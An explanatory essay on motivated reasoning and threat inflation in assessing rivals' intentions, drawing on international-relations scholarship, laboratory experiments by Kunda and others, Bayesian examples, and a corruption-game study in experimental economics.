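# Motivated reasoning and threat inflation in judging rivals' intentions

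## Rivals' intentions and the meaning of threat inflation

Governments and companies often defend a costly or dangerous step by saying they must take it because a rival will. Governments have argued this way for weapons programmes and wars, and AI companies now argue this way for building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most cognitive tasks at least as well as skilled people. The claim may well be true, but it rests on a belief about what the rival will do, and the people who hold that belief often want to take the step anyway.

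Such stakes can bias judgement in either direction. A missile manufacturer benefits if the enemy seems dangerous, while a finance minister who would rather not buy missiles benefits if it seems harmless. Threat inflation, which has its own scholarly literature, means presenting a threat as greater than the available evidence supports, or believing that it is. One source of the opposite error, complacency, is wishful thinking, which means judging an outcome more likely because one wants it.

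### Intentions and capabilities

An actor's capabilities are what it is able to do, and its intentions are what it would do in a range of future circumstances. In *Hypotheses on Misperception*, the political scientist Robert Jervis (1968) described intentions as how a state "feels it will act in a wide range of future contingencies". He added that actors seldom work these out as plans and may not know what they would do.

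The word "contingencies" is important to the argument that we must hurry because our rival will go ahead. The argument gives us a reason to hurry only if the rival would go ahead even if we held back. Watching the rival hurry while we hurry doesn't show what it would do if we held back. A company that spends fast because its competitor does might slow down if the competitor did, or it might use the chance to get ahead. In *War and Misperception*, Jervis (1988) separated errors about a state's motives from errors about the situation it faces. He observed that when another state does something unexpected and unwelcome, decision-makers usually conclude that they misread its motives, and less often suspect that they misread its situation.

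In a 2015 policy brief for International Security, *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course*, the political scientist Sebastian Rosato gave three reasons why intentions are harder to observe than capabilities. First, intentions are private. Even in an open democracy, only a handful of people hold the plans for using force against a major rival, and they can lie about them. Second, states have reasons to misstate their intentions. A state planning an attack may act peaceful to lull its victim, and a peaceful state may act fierce to deter an attacker. Third, intentions change when new leaders arrive, when existing leaders reconsider, or when a new technology or alliance alters what is worth doing. Even perfect knowledge of a state's intentions today would therefore not reveal what they will be in the next decade.

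Rosato concluded that intense competition between the United States and China is virtually inevitable if China completes its rise, a much stronger conclusion than his three reasons support. Glaser, Kydd and colleagues replied to him in *Correspondence* (2015), and scholars still disagree about how much one great power can learn about another's intentions. The main reason for optimism is that states can send costly signals. Keren Yarhi-Milo explained the reasoning in *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013): a hostile state can make a reassuring statement as easily as a friendly one can, so the statement carries no information, whereas a hostile state would be reluctant to make a deep unilateral arms cut. Rosato objected that states rarely make such cuts because the cuts leave them vulnerable. If he is right, observers will seldom see the most informative signals.

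Capabilities can be hard to judge too. Americans in the late 1950s believed in a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour that did not exist. Before the Second World War, as Jervis recounted, few people expected a German blitzkrieg to defeat France, and governments greatly overestimated what strategic bombing could do. Still, people can photograph and count missiles and factories, which makes it tempting to infer intentions from them. Yarhi-Milo argued that intelligence services, which put most of their effort into studying the adversary's arsenal, use it to predict what the adversary means to do.

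### Four explanations for one mistaken alarm

A misperception is a belief about another actor that does not match the facts, whatever caused the error. Suppose a minister warns that a neighbouring state is preparing to attack, but the neighbour has no such plan. There are at least four possible explanations for the warning, and they look alike to an outside observer.

The minister may have made an honest error, reasoning soundly from evidence that happened to mislead. Or she may have shown an unmotivated bias, an error that comes from mental shortcuts or prior expectations rather than from wanting a particular conclusion. Jervis illustrated the effect of expectations with an experiment by the psychologists Jerome Bruner and Leo Postman, who showed subjects playing cards with the suits printed in the wrong colours. The subjects had no stake in the cards' colours, yet they took longer to recognise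 these cards than normal ones and sometimes mistook them for normal cards at first.

Motivated reasoning is reasoning shaped by a goal. In *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025) describe it as people being more likely to reach the conclusions they want to reach. The psychologist Ziva Kunda distinguished directional goals, where a person wants to arrive at a particular conclusion, from accuracy goals, where a person wants to arrive at the correct conclusion, whatever it is. In discussions of rivals, "motivated reasoning" nearly always refers to the directional kind. A minister who reasons this way sincerely believes that a neighbouring state will attack.

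A minister engaged in strategic exaggeration overstates the threat to others without believing the overstatement herself. The standard American example is President Truman's 1947 campaign for aid to Greece and Türkiye, which *The Promise and Peril of Threat Politics* (Rosenberg, 2025) recounts. Senator Arthur Vandenberg purportedly advised Truman to "scare the hell out of the American people", and Dean Acheson, later Truman's secretary of state, acknowledged that the case had sometimes needed language "clearer than truth".

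Authors define "threat inflation" differently. Rosenberg reserves the term for knowing exaggeration and calls sincere alarm-raising "threat emphasis", but she concedes that the two are hard to tell apart without knowing what the speaker intended. In one of her examples, Donald Rumsfeld, as secretary of defense during the Iraq War, told his staff in a memo to "keep elevating the threat". The memo is consistent with knowing exaggeration, but an official who honestly thought the public had grown careless could have written the same words. The broader definition, which covers believing in an exaggerated threat as well as presenting one, is easier to apply because outsiders can often show that a claim went beyond the evidence long before they can show what the speaker privately thought.

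The most obvious way to tell strategic exaggeration from the other three is to look for a gap between what people say in public and what they write in private or do with their own money. Diaries and classified papers can expose such a gap. Finding none is weaker evidence against exaggeration than it seems, because people come to believe their own case. Jervis noted that a leader may start with no clear view of another state and develop one to fit what he has already done. The same can happen in institutions. A Cato Institute chapter on American threat inflation describes new political leaders who grow up amid exaggerated warnings and learn to repeat them, some because it is safe and some because they believe them.

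Ideally, one would test for motivated reasoning by changing a person's stake but not their information, and seeing whether their belief changes. Experimenters can do this by assigning stakes at random. Historians have to compare people who had the same documents but different stakes, and such people usually differ in other ways too. A study by DeWitt Dearborn and Herbert Simon, which Jervis cites, shows the difficulty. They gave business executives from sales, accounting, production and other divisions the same hypothetical data and asked what would be best for the company as a whole. The answers heavily reflected each executive's department. Jervis took this as evidence that experience shapes perception. He may be right, but motivated reasoning explains the result about as well, because a sales executive has spent a career thinking about sales and also does better when the company spends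 more on sales.

An unmotivated bias should appear in people who share the expectation but have nothing to gain, and it should persist when the conclusion is unwelcome. By this test, Jervis doubted that wishful thinking is as common as people suppose. Wishful thinking could explain why the United States misjudged the political climate in Cuba in April 1961, the month of the Bay of Pigs invasion, but so could American officials' belief that all Communist governments are disliked by their people. During the Vietnam War, American officials would have liked to believe that North Vietnam was about to negotiate, yet they interpreted ambiguous signs to mean that it was not. Jervis thought that expectations seemed to influence judgment more than hopes did when the two conflicted.

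Honest error leaves the least evidence. Disinterested people with the same information would likely make the same mistake. Over many cases, honest errors would likely include both overestimates and underestimates of the threat, but a single case cannot show this pattern.

### Why being wrong does not prove bias

If a warning proves false and the people who gave it stood to gain, it doesn't follow that they fooled themselves or lied. One reason is that, as Jervis pointed out, someone who says a thing will happen nine times in ten may still have been right if it fails to happen once. Most judgements about a rival can be checked against only one outcome.

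Disagreement about a rival's intentions does not show that somebody is biased. People who start from different prior beliefs can each handle the evidence correctly and still reach very different conclusions. Suppose a rival does something three times as likely from a hostile state as from a peaceful one. An observer who began with a 10 per cent probability of hostility should move to 25 per cent, and one who began at 50 per cent should move to 75 per cent. Both have followed Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, so motivated reasoning is not needed to explain why they disagree.

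Jervis went further and argued that the evidence available when leaders decide may support the view that later proves wrong as strongly as the correct one, or even more strongly. Critics of complacency tend to forget that a correct judgment, likewise, need not come from better reasoning or evidence. Robert Vansittart, the senior official at the British Foreign Office when Hitler took power, saw early that Germany would rearm as fast as it could to overturn the existing order. Yet Jervis found it unclear that Vansittart had reasoned better, or had more evidence, than the military officials who disagreed with him. Vansittart himself attributed his foresight to knowing the Germans better.

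Sometimes nobody can establish that a belief about a rival's intentions was false. Historians have had the archives of Imperial Germany for generations and, as Rosato notes, still argue over whether it sought security or dominance. Yarhi-Milo reviewed more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports on how British and American observers judged Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union, but explicitly did not assess whether they judged correctly. Doing so would have required first establishing what the leaders of those states actually believed their own intentions were.

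### Measuring inflation

So claims about a threat have to be judged against the evidence people had, or could have had, at the time. *American Foreign Policy and The Politics of Fear*, a volume by Thrall and Cramer, gives the usual definition of threat inflation, which is that elites try to create concern beyond what "a disinterested analysis would justify". Many scholars, including several of the volume's contributors, find this definition imperfect. One difficulty is that someone has to supply the disinterested analysis. According to the Cato Institute chapter, few organizations can afford to monitor foreign missiles, so most information about threats comes from governments or from analysts with ties to them.

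Kaufmann (2004), in *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas*, offered something more usable. He listed four marks, any of which separates inflation from what he called ordinary conservatism:

- claims beyond the range that disinterested experts would find plausible;
- worst-case claims on one factual question after another, when the questions have little to do with each other;
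- double standards for evidence, with an easier test for alarming reports;
- circular logic.

Kaufmann found all four in the American argument for invading Iraq in 2003. Officials cited Saddam Hussein's hostile intentions as evidence that he had weapons of mass destruction, and cited the weapons as evidence of his intentions. Kaufmann claims that the information needed to refute nearly all the administration's assertions was available before the war, both inside and outside the government, which is why this is a finding about inflation and not just hindsight.

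The second mark is probably the most useful to outsiders, because they can apply it without secret information. Jervis had a similar test that also works on complacency. Under his test, beliefs with no logical connection deserve suspicion when they all support one policy. In the winter of 1939, the Soviet Union demanded a military base from Finland. Finns who thought that conceding would be disastrous also tended to think that the Soviets would back down if Finland stood firm. Those who thought that conceding would do little harm tended to think that the Soviets would fight. Each group thus avoided a painful choice. Jervis added that the Finns who favoured concessions were probably right on both counts, so the test identifies reasoning that should be re-examined, not which beliefs are false.

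Kaufmann's marks also leave sincerity open. A true believer and a cynic can both argue in circles.

### Precaution and its price

Precaution means preparing for a danger because being unprepared would be harmful, even if the danger is unlikely. It is the most common defence against a charge of threat inflation, and often a good one.

Suppose that preparing means a loss of 10, and that being unprepared means a loss of 100 if the rival is hostile and none if it is not. If the probability of hostility is *p*, the expected loss from not preparing is 100 × *p*, so preparing is the better choice once *p* exceeds 0.1. If the evidence supports a probability of 0.2, the expected loss is 20, and accepting a loss of 10 to avoid it is sensible, even though the odds are four to one that the rival means no harm. An official who announces a probability of 0.7 adds nothing to the case for preparing.

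The higher figure makes more expensive policies look sensible. A policy costing 50 is worthwhile only if *p* exceeds 0.5. At 0.2, it avoids an expected loss of only 20, but at 0.7 it appears to avoid an expected loss of 70. "Better safe than sorry" therefore justifies the first policy but not the second, which makes sense only if the rival is probably hostile.

| Probability of hostility | Expected loss if unprepared | Policy costing 10 | Policy costing 50 |
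|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5 | does not pay | does not pay |
| 0.2 | 20 | pays | does not pay |
| 0.7 | 70 | pays | pays |

The top row shows the complacent error. Someone who talks the probability down from 0.2 to 0.05 saves 10 but takes on an expected loss of 20.

Exaggerating the damage can make a policy seem worthwhile, just as exaggerating the probability can. At a probability of 0.2, the policy costing 50 is worthwhile if the loss would be above 250. A speaker can also leave out the probability. The Cato Institute chapter compares this to warning a beginner on a gentle New Hampshire ski slope about avalanches, with stories, perhaps all true, of skiers buried in the Canadian Rockies. Colin Powell used the language of precaution to support a war in his February 2003 speech to the UN Security Council, which Kaufmann quotes. He asked whether America should take the risk that Saddam Hussein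 would some day use his weapons, and answered that it would not.

The calculations assume that preparing does not change the rival's intentions. But it does change them in what political scientists call a security dilemma, where one side arms for defence and the other sees a threat and arms in response. The actual loss from the first step is then more than 10.

They also assume that the person deciding stands to lose as much as everyone else. Rosenberg observes that politicians can suffer far more for seeming to underestimate a threat than for overestimating it. That isn't always true, since Mitt Romney was the one who suffered in 2012 when Barack Obama mocked him for calling Russia America's biggest geopolitical threat. An official who would lose 1 from a needless precaution and 100 from a missing one will want to prepare at any probability above 0.01, even without misjudging the rival.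 The official may then have to cite a much higher probability to persuade the people who lose 10 by preparing.

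## Laboratory experiments on motivated reasoning

Early social psychologists assumed that people believe what suits them. In the 1970s critics pointed out that the results of every experiment offered as proof could be explained another way, and some psychologists came to think that no experiment could settle the question.

The dispute lasted partly because few researchers had tried to explain how a wish could turn into a belief. Kunda proposed an explanation in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), which Hutmacher and colleagues call seminal in their 2025 review of the field.

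### How a wish becomes a belief

Kunda argues that people who want to reach a particular conclusion still try to be rational. They adopt it only if they can build a case that would persuade a dispassionate observer. The bias enters as they gather material for that case, because they search memory for facts, general beliefs and rules of inference that would support the conclusion. They may also combine what they find into new theories.

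When an official who wants a new missile programme asks himself whether a neighbouring state is hostile, he might remember last year's border incident more readily than the trade treaty. He might recall that dictatorships start wars, but not that this one has avoided them for 30 years. When he reads a reassuring intelligence report, he may notice that it relies on a single source, a valid objection that he didn't think of when he read an alarming report the week before. Each step is honest, but he doesn't notice that he has used only part of what he knows, or that he could have argued the opposite if he had wanted the money for something else.

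People who want to reach a particular conclusion still need a case for it, which limits what they can believe. In a 1959 experiment, Festinger and Carlsmith induced people to describe a boring task as very enjoyable and exciting. Opinion of the task was initially slightly negative, at −0.45 on a scale from −5 to 5. Among the people who had praised it, the rating rose to 1.35, well short of the enthusiasm they had just expressed. Kunda found the same restraint in many experiments and took it as a sign that people consult what they already know even when they want a particular answer.

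### Caffeine and introversion

In an experiment that Kunda published in 1987, men and women read an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found the article less convincing than women who consumed little. Among men, consumption made no difference. The men served as a comparison group because they presumably held the same beliefs about caffeine but had nothing to fear from the article. Molden and Higgins, in *Motivated Thinking*, describe a follow-up in which the article mentioned only mild health problems and the difference among the women disappeared.

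The comparison with men helps a good deal, but it doesn't rule out every other explanation. Kunda could not assign subjects to consume caffeine, and female heavy consumers may have known something about caffeine and women's health that the other subjects did not. Sherman and Kunda (1989) therefore varied which group was threatened. Some subjects read that caffeine sped up a serious disease, which heavy consumers had reason to reject, and others read that it slowed the disease down, which light consumers had reason to reject. In both cases, the threatened readers were less persuaded, listed fewer strengths in the study's methods and rated those methods as less sound. They could still tell the strong parts of the method from the weak ones, but they judged all of them more harshly.

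Ditto and colleagues (1998) controlled whether people had a reason to doubt a test result. They told all participants that a test had found TAA, a fictitious enzyme, in their bodies. Half heard that TAA was good for health and half that it was bad. People with the bad news largely dismissed the test if its false-positive rate was 10 per cent, and thought only somewhat better of it if the rate was 0.05 per cent. People with the good news rated the test as highly valid at either rate. They overlooked a two-hundredfold difference in reliability, apparently because they saw no reason to examine the test closely. Molden and Higgins explain that being more critical of unwelcome evidence takes effort, and that people are much less critical of it when experimenters keep them mentally busy.

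The biased memory search is harder to observe. Sanitioso, Kunda and Fong (1990) led some subjects to believe that introverts succeed more often, and others that extraverts do, then asked them for memories of their own behaviour. Subjects who believed introverts were more successful recalled more introverted behaviour and tended to recall it first. In another study, subjects given the same belief were also quicker to recall introverted memories and slower to recall extraverted ones. The experimenters then repeated the manipulation on people already known to be introverts or extraverts. Both introverts and extraverts rated themselves as more extraverted when they believed extraverts were more successful, but the extraverts still rated themselves far higher than the introverts did.

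Kunda conceded that subjects might have listed flattering memories just to look good. But she noted that this doesn't explain the speed of recall well, because people have less control over how quickly they recall a memory.

People's wishes can also affect which rules of inference they use. Ginossar and Trope (1987) used a puzzle in which a witness claims that the car in a hit-and-run accident was green. Solvers learn how reliable the witness is and how likely the car was to be green before anyone testified. Most people ignore the second figure. When the experimenters asked subjects to answer as the lawyer for the green-car company, they used it, and gave much lower estimates when green cars were rare. Having a stake in the answer led them to the correct rule, though it may just have made them think harder, as Kunda allowed. Either way, a sound argument doesn't prove that the person making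 it was impartial, since he may have looked only for that argument.

### Judging a partner and an opponent

The experiment closest to judging rivals is one that Klein and Kunda presented at a conference in 1989 and that Kunda describes. Every subject expected to play a history trivia game and saw a man answer a sample of questions perfectly. Some expected him to be their partner, and others their opponent. Those who expected a partner judged him better at history. Those who expected an opponent thought that the average student would also do rather well on the questions and that luck played a larger part in the game, beliefs that make a perfect score less impressive. Even the subjects who expected an opponent rated him above average.

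This is good evidence that the subjects' wishes caused their judgments, because they did not choose their roles, and learning that a man will be your opponent is no evidence of how much history he knows. Klein and Kunda published a similar finding in 1992.

The players in the trivia game erred towards complacency, as one would expect of people who hoped to win. An air force asking for more bombers, or a company asking investors for more money, has a reason to want a formidable opponent, so the same process should make it alarmist. We therefore cannot use the experiment to predict which way officials will err until we know what they want. The experiment also tested judgments of ability, not intentions, and the players lost nothing by underestimating their opponent, whereas a general who underestimates an enemy may lose a war.

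Li, Murata and Li (2010), in *Better Safe Than Sorry*, studied something closer to judgments of intentions. Their participants expected to compete, and read about something that an opponent or another person had done, sometimes under constraint. They then judged that person's character. In two experiments, competitors made too little allowance for the constraint, as the researchers had predicted. Jervis described much the same error in leaders who attribute a state's actions to its motives when its situation forced them. It's less clear here that people's wishes caused the error, because people who expect to face an opponent may assume the worst about him as a precaution, as the paper's title suggests.

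People also need some evidence to justify the conclusion they want. Berscheid and colleagues (1976) found that subjects who expected to date one of three people liked that person more than the other two. Omoto and Borgida (1988) found no such effect among White men who expected to date a White woman and had learned little more about her than her preferences in food and colours. Kunda concluded that wanting to believe something has no effect when people have too little information to justify any conclusion. If she is right, collecting more intelligence on a rival will not necessarily reduce bias, because more ambiguous reports give both alarmed and complacent observers more evidence to support their views.

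Wishes can affect forecasts as well as assessments of people. Marks (1951) asked children whether they would draw a picture card from a mixed pack. The children knew what proportion of the cards had pictures, but more of them expected to draw one when pictures earned them a point than when pictures were undesirable. Kunda suspected that in many such experiments people keep the same probability but interpret it differently, taking 60 per cent to mean "slightly likely" or "somewhat likely" depending on what they hope for. If so, two ministers could agree on the odds that a rival will attack but have different impressions of the danger.

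### When trying to be right helps

Experimenters create an accuracy goal by giving people a stronger reason to avoid a wrong answer, without making any particular answer more attractive. They usually do this through accountability, which means telling subjects in advance that they will have to justify their judgement to someone.

Tetlock (1983) tested the effect of accountability, the expectation of having to justify one's judgments, in a simulated murder trial. People tend to give too much weight to the evidence they hear first, and accountable subjects did so less. Tetlock (1985) examined the tendency to explain people's behavior by their character while neglecting their circumstances. Accountable subjects drew weaker conclusions about a person's character when that person had little choice about how to act, but not when the person had plenty of choice. Mere caution would have weakened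 their conclusions in both cases. Tetlock and Kim (1987) found that accountable subjects predicted other people's answers to a personality test more accurately and were less overconfident about their predictions.

Subjects were less biased only if they knew before seeing the evidence that they would have to justify their judgements. When Tetlock told them after they had seen it, but before they gave their judgements, it had no effect. They had already taken in the evidence carelessly, and Kunda inferred that accuracy goals work by changing how people take in evidence. If a government announces an inquiry into its estimates of a rival after its analysts have read the file, the analysts may therefore defend their estimates better without making them more accurate. Experimenters also found that time pressure increased the same biases.

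Accountability does not improve judgment when people do not know a better way to reason. Tetlock and Boettger (1989) gave subjects useless details about a person along with useful ones. The useless details made predictions less extreme, and this effect was stronger among accountable subjects, apparently because they were trying to use everything they had been told.

These results are also hard to apply to officials, because the subjects in the accuracy experiments mostly had no reason to prefer one answer. Kunda suspected that when people do have a preferred answer, the extra effort could make matters worse, because they would use it to build a better case for what they already wanted to believe. In 1990 nobody had tested this properly. According to Hutmacher and colleagues, later experiments show that incentives and reminders to be accurate can reduce motivated reasoning to a certain degree.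 The evidence on reasoning ability is less consistent and does not justify assuming that clever analysts are immune. Some studies find that people who reason well are less biased, others find that they use their skill to rationalise, and some recent ones find no stable differences between individuals.

A specific instruction seems to reduce motivated reasoning more than an appeal to fairness does. Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) showed supporters and opponents of capital punishment two studies, one finding that it deters crime and one finding that it does not. Each side was more critical of the methods of the study it disagreed with. Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) found that telling people to be objective did not change this bias, but that it disappeared when people were asked what they would have thought of the same study if it had produced the opposite result.

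Kunda's explanation for this gives motive a smaller role than her theory first suggests. A wish may only determine which question people ask themselves, such as "Is he nice?" or "Is he dangerous?" They then look for examples that fit the idea they are testing, as people ordinarily do. Snyder and Cantor (1979) had subjects read a long account of a woman's behaviour and judge, days later, whether she would suit a particular job. Subjects asked about a job for an extravert remembered more extraverted behaviour and thought her better suited to it than subjects asked about a job for an introvert. The subjects had no reason to want her hired. By the same reasoning, an intelligence agency whose minister keeps asking whether a rival is preparing to attack may find too much evidence that the rival is, even if all its analysts would be relieved to learn otherwise.

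### The same pattern without a motive

Miller and Ross (1975) were among the critics who argued that such results can be explained without a motive. An early target was the finding that people take credit for their successes and blame bad luck for their failures. Vanity would explain this, but so would people's expectations. Most people attempt things they expect to succeed at, so a failure looks to them like bad luck.

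The objection applies equally to rivals. Unbiased observers with different priors can end up disagreeing about a rival and about which sources to trust. Suppose two analysts put the probability that a rival is hostile at 0.8 and 0.2. They receive a report of hostility from a source that both think has a one-in-three chance of being perfectly reliable and is otherwise no better than a coin toss. The report is then twice as likely if the rival is hostile (2/3) as if it is peaceful (1/3). Bayes' rule gives the following results for the two analysts and, for comparison, a third whose prior lies between theirs.

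| Probability of hostility before the report | Probability of hostility after it | Probability that the source is reliable, after it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.89 | 0.44 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 0.2 | 0.33 | 0.17 |

All the analysts start with the same opinion of the source. The first becomes nearly certain that the rival is hostile and thinks better of the source, while the last still thinks the rival is probably peaceful and thinks less of the source. Neither has any stake in the answer, although they look like two people believing what suits them. Both also come to think hostility more likely than they did before, which an observer who saw only their final positions would miss.

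A motive can be put into the same arithmetic. *Good News Is Not a Sufficient Condition for Motivated Reasoning* (2020) models a motivated reasoner as someone who treats the wish as an additional piece of evidence, with a weight that is zero for an ordinary Bayesian. In terms of odds:

odds after the report = odds before × strength of the evidence × strength of the wish

The analyst who began at 0.8 had odds of 4 to 1, and evidence of strength 2 doubled them to 8 to 1, or 0.89. The analyst who began at 0.2 had odds of 1 to 4. If he badly wanted the rival to be hostile, and that wish counted like further evidence of strength 16, he would also have ended at 8 to 1 after seeing the same evidence. A reader can't tell from the final figure which analyst had a strong prior belief and which had a strong wish.

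A paper by the political scientists Druckman and McGrath (2019) is a standard reference for this "observational equivalence" problem, which Hutmacher and colleagues treat as one of the main open questions in the field. The problem arises because beliefs and wishes usually come together. An official who wants more missiles probably also believes that the neighbour is hostile, and may want them for that reason. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020) criticised the standard experimental designs on similar grounds, though they did not conclude that motives have no effect on reasoning. The criticism plainly applies to the capital punishment experiment, since people who already had good reason to think that executions deter crime also had good reason to doubt a study that found otherwise.

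Many findings about how people judge excellence can be explained with or without motivated reasoning. Dunning, Leuenberger and Sherman (1995) note that people tend to describe a good leader as someone like themselves, and that ambitious people consider ambition more important than others do. Ambitious people may be flattering themselves, or they may have seen ambition work more often.

One response is to look at how people reach a conclusion instead of which one they reach. *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026), which applies the distinction to AI systems, compares an analyst who objectively updates a strong prior with one who looks for evidence that supports a favoured outcome. Both might read the same reports of election irregularities and reach the same conclusion, but only the second searched selectively. Checking for selective search is useful but doesn't remove the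 problem entirely, because a person with a well-founded prior may sensibly spend more time checking a report that contradicts it, just as a chemist would check the scales if a measurement contradicted a known law.

One weakness of the objection is that it ignores how people form their priors. If the first analyst reached 0.8 by spending years choosing sources that suited his views, applying Bayes' rule correctly now preserves the earlier bias. Hutmacher and colleagues describe a continuing disagreement about whether people in his position are rational. Some researchers think it reasonable to be more suspicious of evidence that contradicts one's view, while others hold that judgments of a study's quality should not depend on its result. More experiments will not settle this disagreement, because it is about how people ought to reason.

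### Designs that separate wishes from beliefs

Random assignment is the simplest remedy, and the trivia game is the best example of it, but it is not always enough. The enzyme experiment assigned good and bad news at random. But most students assume they are healthy, as Kunda pointed out about earlier studies of this type, so they have some reason to doubt a test that finds something wrong with them.

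Other experimenters have manipulated emotion. Gollwitzer, Earle and Stephan (1982) gave people an intelligence test and then had them ride a stationary bicycle hard while waiting for the result. Those who heard the result after one minute knew that exercise was making their hearts pound. After five minutes, people were still worked up but no longer connected it with the exercise, so they took it for a reaction to the result. After nine minutes, they had calmed down. Only the five-minute group showed a strong tendency to credit success to ability and blame failure on bad luck. Molden and Higgins count this as evidence of motive. Prior beliefs about one's own intelligence seem unlikely to explain the difference, since it is hard to see why they would vary with the length of the wait.

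Celniker and Ditto (2024) measured beliefs and wishes separately. Participants stated whether they thought a policy was effective and whether they supported it, then rated the methods of a fictitious study of the policy. Only some of them knew the study's results. Both prior beliefs and wishes contributed to biased ratings. Hutmacher and colleagues, who describe the experiment, call such designs a first step, since people may believe that a policy works only because they want it to, and then report the belief and the wish as though they were separate.

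Thaler (2020), in *The Fake News Effect*, made prior beliefs irrelevant by first asking subjects for the median of their beliefs about a quantity, meaning the figure they considered as likely to be too high as too low. A source that might or might not be truthful then told them that the figure was too high or too low, and they had to judge whether to trust the source. They considered both messages equally likely to be true, so neither gave them any reason to change their opinion of the source, like the middle analyst in the table, whose trust stayed at 0.33. If people trust the message more when it favours their politics, different priors can't be the reason.

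Thaler used this method to find evidence of politically motivated reasoning on immigration, income mobility, crime, racial discrimination, gender, climate change and gun laws. This is probably the most direct answer yet to Miller and Ross, although it depends on people knowing their own median and reporting it carefully. The method could easily be applied to judgments about rivals. An experimenter could ask officials to estimate how many missiles a neighbour has, then test whether those who want a larger budget put more trust in a source that says their estimate is too low.

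Kunda answered critics who claimed that known mental shortcuts could explain all the results without motives. She argued that by 1990 experiments had shown that motives do operate, because some of the effects depended on emotional arousal. Explaining the other results without motives required a separate assumption for each, such as a special belief about caffeine held only by women who consume a lot of it, so motives were the simpler explanation. Her argument is persuasive about the literature as a whole, but it cannot settle any single disputed judgement, where one special assumption may happen to be true.

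These experiments do not establish how large the bias will be outside the laboratory. A small distortion could have large effects if people commit to a single explanation. *Biased Agents, Extreme Beliefs* (2026) distinguishes Bayesian reasoners, who keep several competing models and adjust the weight on each, from "best-fit" reasoners, who choose the one that best fits the information. If the evidence slightly favours the view that a rival is arming out of fear, a mild wish to believe that it is preparing to attack would shift a Bayesian's weights a little, but could make a best-fit reasoner switch views.

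### Replication and the kinds of stake that matter

Much of this evidence is more than 30 years old and predates the stricter methods psychologists adopted after failed replications. Hutmacher and colleagues would like more systematic replication of the core findings, but they report that researchers have reproduced the central effect many times across different subjects, designs, materials and measures. Liberman and Chaiken found a similar result to the caffeine study in a 1992 experiment, in which the women with most to fear from reports about caffeine were the least convinced, tried hardest to find flaws and found the most.

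The evidence for the steps in Kunda's theory varies in strength. It is clearest for biased evaluation. People also tend to seek out information that agrees with them, but the strength of this tendency varies considerably between studies. The memory search, which is central to her account, has the weakest support. A 1999 meta-analysis by Eagly and colleagues found that people remember congenial information better, but the effect was small and uneven, and a 2022 study by Vedejová and Čavojová suggested that selective memory often plays no prominent role. People sometimes remember arguments against their views very well because they want to answer them. The official in the example above may thus remember the trade treaty perfectly but have a reason ready for discounting it.

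Researchers also disagree about whether people, once they have judged the evidence, revise their beliefs more in response to good news than bad. Several experiments seemed to show that they do. Critics answered that the pattern could be a statistical artefact of the experiments' designs, and defenders of the finding have disputed that criticism.

Professional training does not seem to prevent this bias. A 2024 study by Neal and colleagues, which Hutmacher and colleagues cite, found that clinical psychologists making diagnoses also preferred information that agreed with them. This is some reason to expect the same of intelligence analysts, but the study did not test them.

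It is also unclear which stakes are strong enough to bias reasoning. Kunda counted any wish about the outcome of a piece of reasoning, including a wish for money or less work. Carpenter (2019) argued that such wishes bias people only to the extent that they involve identity. On this view, a coffee drinker resists bad news about coffee because drinking it is part of who he is. Some experiments suggest otherwise, because they find similar biases in abstract learning tasks unrelated to the self. *Good News Is Not a Sufficient Condition for Motivated Reasoning* used Thaler's method in reverse to identify which kinds of question produce the bias, and concluded that a belief being pleasant is not enough. A missile manufacturer's stake in an enemy being dangerous is mostly financial, while a general who has spent 30 years preparing to fight that enemy also has his identity at stake. If Carpenter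 is right, the general is more likely to deceive himself.

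## Experiments in which thinking ill of others pays

People often excuse taking from someone by saying that the other person would have done the same to them. Whoever gains most by taking has the strongest reason to believe this excuse. The trivia game could not test this, because its players judged an opponent's knowledge and did nothing to him. Experimental economists have tested it with games in which one player can take another's money and has to guess what the other will do. They randomly assign how much each player can take, and they pay for correct guesses, so a player who fools himself may lose money.

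### The corruption game

In *Conveniently upset*, Di Tella, Perez-Truglia and colleagues (2015) paired students in Argentina as an "Allocator" and a "Seller". Each student earned 10 tokens by doing a few dull tasks. The Allocator then divided the 20 tokens between them. At the same time, the Seller chose how to sell all 20 to the experimenter. He could get a high price, or a low price plus a side payment that went to him alone, much as an official might sell a state company cheaply in return for a bribe. Neither player knew the other's choice.

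In the second of two versions, a token was worth 1.50 pesos at the high price and 0.50 at the low one, and the side payment was 5 pesos. If the Seller chose the low price and took the side payment, the Allocator would earn 5 pesos and the Seller 10 unless the Allocator took some of the Seller's tokens. Taking five tokens from this corrupt Seller would be fair, because each of them would then earn 7.50. Taking five from an honest Seller, who had chosen the high price, would be greedy, because the Allocator would earn 22.50 pesos and the Seller only 7.50.

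The experimenters let some Allocators move up to eight tokens and others only two. Sellers did not know which limit applied to their partner, and Allocators knew this, so Allocators could not use the limit to predict what the Seller would do. But an Allocator who could take eight tokens had more to gain from thinking ill of the Seller.

After dividing the tokens but before learning their earnings, Allocators said whether they thought their own Seller had taken the side payment. They also guessed what percentage of all the Sellers in the room had taken it, and a correct guess earned them 5 pesos.

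In the second version, Allocators who could take up to eight tokens took 6.6 on average, and those who could take up to two took 1.4. In the eight-token group, 85 per cent thought their own Seller was corrupt, against 48 per cent in the two-token group. On average, the eight-token group guessed that 64 per cent of all the Sellers were corrupt, and the two-token group guessed 48 per cent. The first version, with only 32 Allocators, had given similar results. In an early draft of the paper, Di Tella and Perez-Truglia (2011) reported a gap of about 40 percentage points on the yes-or-no question and about 20 on the percentage question. The smaller gap was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.078).

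These effects are large for such small sums. The percentage question measures the change in belief better than the yes-or-no question does. The gap on the yes-or-no question probably overstates the change, because an Allocator who moves from 45 to 55 per cent confidence switches her answer from no to yes.

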